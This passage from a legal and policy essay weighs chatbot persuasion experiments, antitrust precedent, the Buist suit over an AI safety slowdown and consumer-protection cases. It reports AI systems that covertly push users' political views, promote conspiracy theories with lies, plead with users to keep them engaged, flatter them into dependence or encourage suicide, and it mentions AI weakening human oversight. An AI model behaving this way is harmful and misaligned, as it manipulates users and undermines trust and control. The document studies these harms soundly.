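In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested chatbot persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, since people seldom ask a chatbot to argue with them about policy for a quarter of an hour. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

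The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument.

This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against small ones. By the formula used earlier for wellbeing trials, a trial would need about 13,600 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that number. A one-point effect could still matter. If an assistant moved one voter in a hundred from yes to no, a proposal that would have won with 50.9 per cent would get 49.9 per cent and lose.

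The experimental chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed. In a real vote, the shifts towards yes would partly cancel out the shifts towards no. A slanted assistant would push everyone in the same direction, so the same average change per person could have a larger effect on the result.

Some writers think the laboratory findings have little bearing on politics outside the laboratory. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't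 panic, yet*, also thought that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Both may be right about dramatic effects, but a one-point effect would be almost impossible to detect in an election result because so much else changes between elections.

### False answers that users prefer

Persuasion harms public knowledge only if it makes people's beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

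The AI could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage in the experiment. Participants who talked to the AI that promoted the theory rated it more informative and more collaborative than the other group rated theirs, and they came away trusting AI more. An economist who judged a product's quality by user ratings would conclude that the misleading version was better.

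Other results are more encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the accurate conversations greatly improved the posts, while the misleading ones made little difference. If people behave the same way on real social media, corrections may reach non-users more easily than falsehoods do. An assessment that counted only harm to non-users would then miss this benefit.

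The harm also depends heavily on how a developer sets up its model. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when the AI announced that it would try to persuade people or treated the exchange as a debate, but they did so far less when researchers told it not to use evidence.

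Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate. They pointed out that political advocacy is often misleading already, so AI could leave citizens better or worse informed depending on what it replaces. A fair assessment would compare an assistant with the websites, relatives and campaign leaflets people would otherwise rely on, not with a perfect source.

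These experiments measure what individuals believe after a conversation, not whether a country's opinions become more alike when most people ask the same assistant, or whether people who get their answers from AI read less news. Competition law has dealt with both concerns, but as losses to rival publishers.

### The Associated Press case

The main American precedent on competition in news is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and let them obstruct applications from their own competitors. If a member objected, the applicant had to win a members' vote and make a payment based on what its rivals had paid since 1900. A new morning newspaper in New York would have had to pay more than $1.4 million.

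The Court held that the by-laws were illegal restraints of trade, regardless of their effect so far. AP argued that the reading public had lost nothing, because anyone could get AP news by buying a member newspaper. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, rejected the argument. He compared publishers to businesses that sell food, steel or aluminium and did not ask whether readers in any city were less well informed.

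Black also wrote that the public's welfare depends on information "from diverse and antagonistic sources". He was answering AP's claim that the First Amendment's protection of the press exempted it from the Sherman Act, and he meant that the amendment does not protect publishers who combine to keep others from publishing. People who want antitrust to protect public debate often rely on that line, but the by-laws were already unlawful because they suppressed competition.

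Justice Felix Frankfurter's approach would have gone further, making harm to public knowledge part of the rule of reason. He wrote separately that "[t]ruth and understanding are not wares like peanuts or potatoes", and he thought the by-laws unreasonable because they interfered with the basic functions of a free press. No other justice joined his opinion, and the rule that Stevens stated in *Professional Engineers* leaves little room for his approach. Frankfurter also did not have to decide how to treat an agreement that reduced competition but left the public better informed, because AP's by-laws were not such an agreement.

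The case would be useful if several AI developers bought exclusive access to a large news archive and agreed to keep new rivals out. A challenger could then rely on the exclusion without having to prove that anyone believed anything false. It would not help if each developer had its own licence and all their assistants misreported the same story, because the developers would not have excluded any rivals.

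### Viewpoint competition

The U.S. Department of Justice has since argued, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), that a loss of viewpoints can itself be an antitrust harm. It filed the statement in *Children's Health Defense v. Washington Post*, a lawsuit by online publishers and a non-profit group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The plaintiffs accuse the *Washington Post*, the BBC, AP and Reuters of agreeing with the large internet platforms to exclude rival reporting on Covid-19 and American politics. The news organisations reply that they shared information about harmful disinformation, and that each platform decided for itself what to remove.

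The defendants also argued that antitrust law does not recognise an injury to competition in the "marketplace of ideas". The department disagreed, though it took no position on whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It reasoned that news organisations compete on the quality of their information and the variety of their perspectives as well as on price. If readers value that quality and variety, an agreement that reduces them makes the product worse. The department cited *Professional Engineers* in support.

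This is the argument for treating wellbeing as product quality, applied to news, and it has the same limits. The department distinguished the plaintiffs from presidential candidates who had sued over their exclusion from a televised debate. The candidates lost their case because the harm was to political rather than commercial competition. Under the department's theory, a publisher that loses its audience can sue, and the loss to a reader who wanted the missing articles counts as harm. The theory does not cover the harm to a citizen who never reads the news but has to live with the election result.

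The theory also has no direct way to account for whether a claim is true. The plaintiffs say the defendants suppressed, among other things, claims that face masks do not prevent the spread of Covid-19. If many readers want to read such claims, an agreement to exclude them can harm competition even if the claims are false and the public ends up better informed. The defendants could respond that readers value accuracy too. The department accepts that voluntary quality standards can help competition if they have proper safeguards, and the Supreme Court has similarly accepted that limits on misleading dental advertisements might. But the defendants would have to show that their standard improved competition among news organisations, not just that fewer people believed something false.

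Commentators disagree about what the theory means for free speech. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *DOJ Should Treat Viewpoint Discrimination As Antitrust Violation* (2025) welcomed it as a long-overdue correction. Reason's *The Department of Justice Just Sided with RFK Jr. Group's Claim* (2025) argued that using antitrust law against publishers' boycotts undermines free speech.

Someone challenging the merger of the two free AI assistants in the earlier example could use this theory to argue that users would lose an independent source of answers. The challenger would need evidence that users care about having one, which may not exist if most people only want a single quick reply. The British media merger test avoids this problem because it lets a minister consider plurality whether or not readers would pay for it.

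### Publishers' complaints about AI summaries

Publishers have made a more familiar kind of competition complaint about Google's AI Overviews, which places a generated summary above the usual list of links, and its AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the groups complained to the European Commission in October 2026 about the effect of these features on their visibility, traffic and business models. They say they depend on Google to reach readers, and that Google uses their articles to produce answers that people read instead of visiting their sites. The complaint adds to an investigation the Commission opened in December 2025.

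The groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, so it is not yet evidence of how much less news people read. A fall in visits would also be ambiguous, because some readers may get all they need from the summary, while others may miss a qualification later in the article that changes the story.

Publishers also want more control over how Google uses their work. In June 2026 Google let websites opt out of its AI search features without losing their ordinary ranking, on the same day the UK ordered it to offer publishers that choice. The Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, writes that a publisher that stays in lets Google answer readers' questions with its reporting, but one that opts out may disappear from the part of the page people see first.

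A French press association has instead asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these complaints has yet produced a finding against the summaries themselves. In 2026 the EU fined Google €460 million over how it ran its search engine, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the finding does not cover AI Overviews.

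Lost revenue is easy to count, and it can lead to a loss of public knowledge. Suppose a local newspaper can earn $60,000 in advertising from an investigation that costs $50,000, and the investigation would expose a fraud that is costing the town $1 million. If AI summaries divert a third of the readers, revenue falls to $40,000 and the newspaper drops the project. The newspaper loses the $10,000 profit it would have made, a hundredth of what the town loses. A competition authority would normally consider only the newspaper's loss and any harm to its customers. Even so, if the authority made the search company pay $20,000 to use the articles, the investigation would be profitable again.

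The remedy works in this example because the newspaper would spend the money on reporting, but a publisher could also keep the payment and still cut its newsroom. Revenue also doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate. A correct summary of the investigation and one that names the wrong official could reduce the newspaper's visits by the same amount. The publisher would then have the same complaint about lost traffic in both cases, although the second summary does much more harm to public knowledge. Paying for the articles would resolve the competition complaint even if the search company kept misreporting them and readers still believed the errors.

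### Trials of whole towns

The most useful evidence would come from trials that randomly assign towns instead of individuals. A developer could give 100 towns a version of its assistant that checks answers about local issues more carefully, and 100 similar towns the ordinary version. Independent researchers would agree on a list of factual questions beforehand. After six months, they would survey residents, including people who never use the assistant, on those questions, the news they read and the sources they trust. They could also compare how varied opinions were in the two sets of towns.

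If non-users in the towns with the more careful assistant also knew more, the trial would have found a benefit to people outside the market. If knowledge did not differ even among regular users, critics would have little reason to blame that assistant for public confusion. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other and 200 towns may be too few to detect a small effect.

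Google launched its AI search features in France on 22 July 2026, later than in many other countries. Researchers could compare French news publishers' traffic and hiring before and after that date with those of publishers elsewhere, and test readers' knowledge of the stories that the features had summarised. They would have to account for anything else that changed in France at the time. Comparing publishers that opted out with those that stayed in would be less reliable, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

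Even if a loss of knowledge were clear, researchers would have to put a monetary value on it. They could ask residents how they would vote on a small tax to fund better checking, since people may support a shared payment that they would not make alone. They could also trace how the false beliefs affected decisions with known costs, such as the choice of a treatment plant. A regulator limited to economic effects could use either figure.

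Some of the loss might never change how people vote, what they buy or how they answer a survey about taxes. If a trial found that people knew less but made the same choices as before, an economic test would show no harm. People would then have to decide whether it matters that the public understands its own affairs, and more data on prices would not help them decide.

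## Whether courts can weigh safety against lost competition in AI agreements

Good evidence about loneliness or public knowledge helps a defendant only if the judge will consider it. The engineers had evidence about safety, but the Supreme Court ruled it irrelevant. Courts could also refuse to consider such evidence from AI developers who agree on a safety measure, and a lawsuit against four of these developers may show whether courts will.

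### Buist v. Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and improving safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

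The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the country. They allege that the companies behind them violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

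The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

The plaintiffs also rely on what the executives said about antitrust law to argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

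This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a cautious company might ask for a waiver even if its plans are lawful. Section 1 also requires an agreement, such as when one developer delays a model because a rival has promised to delay one too. A developer that delays a model because it finds a rival's essay convincing has acted alone. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence of contact between the companies, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to develop models.

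The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which is what Stevens told the engineers to do.

The press reports date from the days after the filing, before any judge had ruled. Because the case is so new, the judge has probably not yet decided whether the plaintiffs have described an agreement at all. If the companies win on that point, the court will not address safety.

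If the case goes further, the subscribers' loss will be much easier to measure than any gain in safety. Suppose the companies delayed an upgrade by four months, and the upgrade was worth $3 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. Each subscriber would lose $12, for a total of $120 million, and triple damages would come to $360 million. If the delay also prevented an accident that would have injured people who had never subscribed, a court that considered only competition would deduct nothing for that benefit.

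### Felstead's doubts about an agreed pause

The companies may not reach the three-step test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that a court could treat an agreed pause in AI development as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se. Courts sometimes make an exception when they have little experience with a type of agreement or when, as in sport, the product could not exist without cooperation. The companies could ask for a full inquiry by arguing that no court has experience with AI pauses.

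Felstead examined a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until everyone had met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange this:

- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
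- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may well condemn it without hearing their reasons.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The developers would want firm commitments, checks on one another and penalties for cheating, since a pause is unlikely to last without them. Those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

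Felstead thought most other kinds of safety cooperation, including testing each other's models and sharing accident reports, would probably survive a full inquiry. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cited *Professional Engineers* in doubting that a court would accept safety as a justification for a pause, even under the rule of reason. The best counter-argument, also given in the article, is that AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The scale of the danger might persuade a judge. But the Court's rule excludes harm to outsiders, such as the motorist under the badly designed bridge, so that part of the argument would need a change in the law.

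### O'Keefe's argument about what buyers know

O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, looked for a defence that a court could accept under existing law. O'Keefe argued that a court could plausibly give a full inquiry to a hypothetical ethical rule forbidding AI engineers to build unsafe AI, instead of condemning it per se. The rule would have to come from a professional body, leave prices and output alone, and correct a market failure.

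O'Keefe had in mind a market failure in which engineers know much more than their clients about whether an AI system is safe. In *California Dental*, the Supreme Court thought that limits on misleading advertisements might help competition because patients find dental work hard to judge. A rule against unsafe AI could similarly protect clients from defects they cannot see. O'Keefe stressed that the risk to the public is not the relevant market failure, because the benefit must go to consumers. Engineers who adopted the rule to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to defend it as protection for their clients.

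O'Keefe also drew on medical ethics. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who rejected scientific methods, and applied this rule to chiropractors. When chiropractors sued, a federal appeals court held in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983) that the association's concern for patients was enough to avoid per se treatment. The association still lost after a second trial, so avoiding per se treatment does not guarantee that a defendant will win.

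The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has advised that an engineer may not remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, and that a computer engineer may not write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to engineering ethics rules apart from the bidding case, and took this as a sign that similar rules for AI would be fairly safe from antitrust challenge. This is weak evidence, because few customers would sue over exit lights, whereas AI subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay.

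O'Keefe did not claim that courts would accept the rule. The argument fits *Buist* poorly because the defendants are companies, not a professional body, and the plaintiffs allege an agreement about the general pace of development, not about a hidden defect in a particular product. The argument would be stronger if developers withheld a model because it gave its users dangerous medical advice, and weaker if they withheld it because it could help a stranger build a weapon.

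### The request for an exemption

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would make these arguments unnecessary. Law360 reported that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want to keep rivals out. According to Fortune, Trump had already rejected their calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

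FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that the president would set AI policy, according to Godoy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

Critics outside the administration agree with him about the exemption, sometimes for other reasons. Hanley and Rao called the companies' request a ruse. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that companies can police themselves at all. In October she dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to do so. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said, and she called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*,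 2026). If Khan is right, an exemption would weaken competition and produce little safety in return, however sincere the companies are.

The companies' supporters could reply that Congress may not act. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will become one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, and identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on it. If so, refusing an exemption could leave some risks unaddressed.

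### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower exemption in July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would let companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI to reduce those risks.

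The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Their announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), does not mention agreements to delay AI. It includes statements of support from Google, now a defendant in *Buist*, and from groups as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It also states that the bill prohibits price fixing, market division and boycotts, but the bill applies that prohibition only to information sharing.

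Companies that agreed to delay AI would also have to notify the Justice Department beforehand of the risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than reducing the risk was insubstantial. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The notices would be secret, so subscribers might not learn that their chatbot's developer had agreed to limit it.

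The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- A hostile foreign state steals, copies, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a probable significant effect on security or national public health or safety.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
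- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

The list includes neither users' wellbeing nor public knowledge. Public health appears only in connection with critical infrastructure, so widespread loneliness would not qualify. The bill mentions "deceptive" activity by AI only where that activity weakens oversight of the system. Companies might be able to cite the first risk if they limited a foreign government's use of AI for election propaganda, provided the threat to national security was significant. They could not cite it for limiting an American campaign's use of the same model.

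The bill would not have protected the alleged agreement in *Buist* either, unless the companies had notified the Justice Department first. It could make other safety agreements slightly harder to defend, because a judge might infer that Congress had chosen which risks deserved an exemption and left the rest to ordinary antitrust law.

### A pact to let users say goodbye

Companies that made an agreement to protect wellbeing would have to defend it under a three-step test. First, the challenger must prove that the agreement harms competition. The companies must then prove that it also benefits competition. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing a less restrictive way to get that benefit.

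Suppose five makers of companion chatbots have 4 million of the country's 5 million paying subscribers. They agree to drop two features. One makes the chatbot plead with users who want to end a conversation, and the other makes users argue with the chatbot before they can cancel a subscription. Each maker still sets its own prices and competes on everything else. Some subscribers who enjoyed the attention sue.

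The makers would first have to persuade the judge not to condemn the pact per se. O'Keefe cites *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. The Court added that safety standards can still help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing them. Most lower courts had therefore examined product standards in full. The five makers would have a better chance if independent psychologists wrote the standard and any company could adopt it than if the makers' chief executives agreed on it privately.

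The subscribers would then have to prove harm to competition. Suppose average use falls from 40 hours a month to 30, and monthly cancellations rise from 120,000 to 200,000. Of the extra 80,000 people who cancel, 50,000 move to another companion chatbot and 30,000 give up chatbots. The subscribers would argue that the lost hours and the 30,000 lost customers are a fall in output. The makers would answer that many of these people had already wanted to stop.

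If the judge found harm to competition, the makers' best justification would be the 50,000 people who switched chatbots. A chatbot that is hard to leave protects its maker from rivals, so making it easier to leave forces every maker to work harder to keep its users. Because this is a benefit to competition itself, the judge would not have to measure loneliness to count it.

The makers could also argue that the pact helps people choose. A new subscriber cannot easily tell how hard a chatbot will be to leave, and by the time they find out they may be attached to it. The Supreme Court noted a similar problem in *California Dental*: "[p]atients' attachments to particular professionals, the rationality of which is difficult to assess". With a recognised standard, subscribers would know before they signed up that they could leave freely.

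The makers would find it harder to prove that the pact improves wellbeing, and therefore quality. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable harm to emotional health from friendlier chatbots, and they did not test pleading. The makers would need to run a trial of the features they had dropped.

The makers would have to explain carefully why they needed an agreement. If they said that each feared losing revenue to rivals by dropping the features alone, they would in effect be saying that competition makes chatbots worse, which is the same kind of argument the engineers made. A better argument would be that customers cannot tell which chatbots plead, so a maker gets little credit for stopping until there is a standard customers recognise.

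Finally, the subscribers could propose a less restrictive arrangement, such as a setting that turns the pleading off. When Allcott and colleagues gave social media users an optional tool for limiting their use, most used it, which suggests a setting might work. The makers would have to show that a setting would work much less well than removing the pleading. They have a stronger case on cancellation, because a setting does little for someone who has already decided to leave. A judge might therefore uphold the part of the pact about cancelling and strike down the part about ending conversations.

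### A pact to limit political persuasion

Suppose four developers, whose assistants answer 90 per cent of the country's questions, agree that their assistants will not try to change anyone's view of a candidate or ballot measure, even if a customer asks them to. A campaign that wanted to use an assistant to canvass voters sues the developers, as does a subscriber who enjoys arguing about politics.

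Customers who wanted AI for political persuasion have lost a service because rival developers jointly refused to supply it, just as insurers lost one when dentists jointly withheld X-rays. These customers could also use the Justice Department's theory that a loss of viewpoints is a loss of quality. But if the judge considered the whole market for AI assistants, and political persuasion was a tiny part of it, they might fail to prove a substantial effect on competition. The developers would then win without having to justify the pact.

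If they did have to justify the pact, they would struggle. Its main benefit is that voters would decide with less pressure from machines, and most of that benefit goes to the public, as in the water treatment plant example. The campaign is a customer that wants persuasion, so it gains nothing from the pact. The voters it hoped to persuade are outside the transaction, so protecting them does not count in the pact's favor.

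A narrower pact would be easier to defend if the developers agreed only that an assistant will not secretly push its own users towards a political opinion. Users who are pushed this way are customers who are not getting the neutral help they thought they had chosen, so the developers could compare the rule to a limit on misleading advertising.

Even then, the evidence might show little benefit to users, because Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion moved opinion very little. Users also may not object to persuasion they do not notice, and Costello and colleagues found that people trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory.

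The challengers could also suggest less restrictive arrangements. An assistant could announce that it was arguing for one side, or the developers could require it to use only accurate information. Each developer could independently refuse political work, and OpenAI already limits the use of its tools for campaigning.

| | Pact to let users leave | Pact to limit political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
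| Harm a challenger could show | Fewer hours of use and some lost customers | A service that campaigns and some users wanted |
| Best justification | Users can switch to rivals more easily | Users get the neutral help they expected |
| Who gets most of the benefit | Paying customers | The public |
| Less restrictive option | A setting that turns pleading off | Disclosure, an accuracy rule or separate policies |
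| Likely result | Could win, especially on cancelling | Loses if it has to be justified, unless limited to covert persuasion |

The amount of harm each pact prevents has little effect on the result. If the persuasion pact saved the public $100 million and the other pact saved subscribers $5 million, the second would still have the better defence, because its benefit goes to customers and comes from stronger competition.

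### What would settle the dispute

A decision in *Buist* would help only if it addressed safety. If the judge found no agreement, or the companies settled as MIT did, nobody would learn whether the safety defence works. If the judge held an agreed slowdown illegal per se, other developers would know not to try one, but makers of companion chatbots could still argue that their agreement was an ordinary product standard.

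The most informative ruling would be an appeals court's decision, after a full inquiry into a safety agreement, on whether better wellbeing for customers counts as a benefit to competition. The pact to let users leave might not produce such a ruling, because a judge could uphold it for making switching easier without addressing wellbeing. A pact that made chatbots less distressing without making them easier to leave would be a better test. The Supreme Court already held in *Professional Engineers* that benefits to the public cannot justify a restraint, and only the Court or Congress can change that rule.

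Federal agencies could give some guidance sooner. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

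ICLE has asked the agencies to bring back a safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent and to create another, with a limit of 25 per cent, for joint research. Neither would help the five makers in the example, who have 80 per cent of subscribers. ICLE has also asked the agencies to confirm favourable treatment for work on safety standards that is open to all companies on equal terms, which might help them. To settle more of the dispute, the agencies would also have to say whether they count a customer's loneliness or dependence as a loss of quality, and what evidence they would accept.

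Developers could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it would respond to a specific plan. The chatbot makers, for example, could submit their pact before adopting it. Neither a favourable answer nor new guidelines would stop subscribers or a state from suing.

Congress could also protect companies from private lawsuits by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees certain joint ventures a full inquiry and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, each subscriber would then recover $12 instead of $36. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests adding an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Under that exception, a court would still have to decide whether safety counts as a benefit.

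Congress could avoid that question by requiring the safety measure itself. If a statute banned chatbots from pleading with users who want to leave, the makers would not need an agreement to end the practice, and a judge would not have to weigh users' wellbeing against lost competition.

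## Whether other laws catch what the test leaves out

A statute against chatbots that plead with users would address one harm that antitrust law doesn't. People who want to keep the rule of reason narrow rely on such laws, existing or future, to cover the harms it leaves out. The United States already has several such laws that apply to a developer acting alone and don't require proof of harm to competition. They work best when someone has died or become seriously ill and a lawyer can trace the injury to a chatbot. They do much less about slight harm to millions of users, and very little about a less informed public.

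### The FTC's unfairness test

Separately from its antitrust work, the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Under a 1994 statute, 15 U.S.C. 45(n), it can call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Congress added these conditions after a dispute much like the one over the rule of reason. In the 1970s the FTC used its unfairness power against practices it thought violated public policy. It later called this a misuse that had alarmed Congress (FTC, 2003). The agency narrowed this power in a 1980 policy statement, but a clear enough public policy could still settle a case. The 1994 statute bars the FTC from using public policy as its main reason for finding a practice unfair.

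Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users who try to cancel, and 100,000 of them pay $20 a month for two months longer than they wanted, losing $4 million together. The FTC could count all of it, because under its statement money is the usual kind of injury and a small harm to many people can be substantial.

Suppose the same users also become lonelier. According to the statement, "[e]motional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A footnote allows for extreme cases with clear tangible injury, and compares them to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. But health and safety risks can count even without financial loss. So if the medical evidence supported it, a lawyer would do better to describe a user's condition as depression than as sadness.

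Courts have sometimes interpreted harm more broadly than the statement does. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2007), a federal trial judge counted the emotional harm to people whose private phone records a website had sold. They had never been the website's customers, so the test can cover harm to some outsiders. But some of them had been stalked or harassed, which is far more tangible than being slightly lonelier for a year.

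A developer would argue that users can avoid the harm by closing the app. According to its statement, the FTC acts when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. One example is a dance studio whose salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. Pleading is milder, but users' failed attempts to stop would be good evidence of an obstacle. The agency would not have to prove that the developer lied. Lenders argued before the D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, that the agency could intervene only against deceit, coercion or hidden information, but the court upheld the agency's ban on certain loan terms.

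The agency's last step is to weigh the injury against the benefits. It also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate. If other users valued the chatbot's attention at $6 million, the $4 million in unwanted fees would not outweigh that benefit. The result would then depend on whether the agency could also count the loneliness.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It used its power to study an industry, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It has since begun an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that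 it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, says the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Those documents would be more useful for a case about misleading safety claims than for one about dependence.

### False claims of safety

A case about misleading claims avoids much of the difficulty of valuing distress, because the government mainly has to show that a company misled its customers about something important to them. Eight states took this approach when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also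 cite some models' flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want financial penalties. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

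Deception claims are easiest to bring when the customer's loss is financial. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let part of a suit proceed against Anthropic over how much use its top subscriptions include, because the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). But a developer can avoid a deception claim by promising less. If it prominently warned users that its chatbot was habit-forming and made some people lonelier, some users would still become lonelier even though the developer had deceived nobody.

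### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the suits that followed

People who have suffered a serious injury can sue the developer themselves. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on the company's chatbots before he died by suicide. She argued that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn of the danger.

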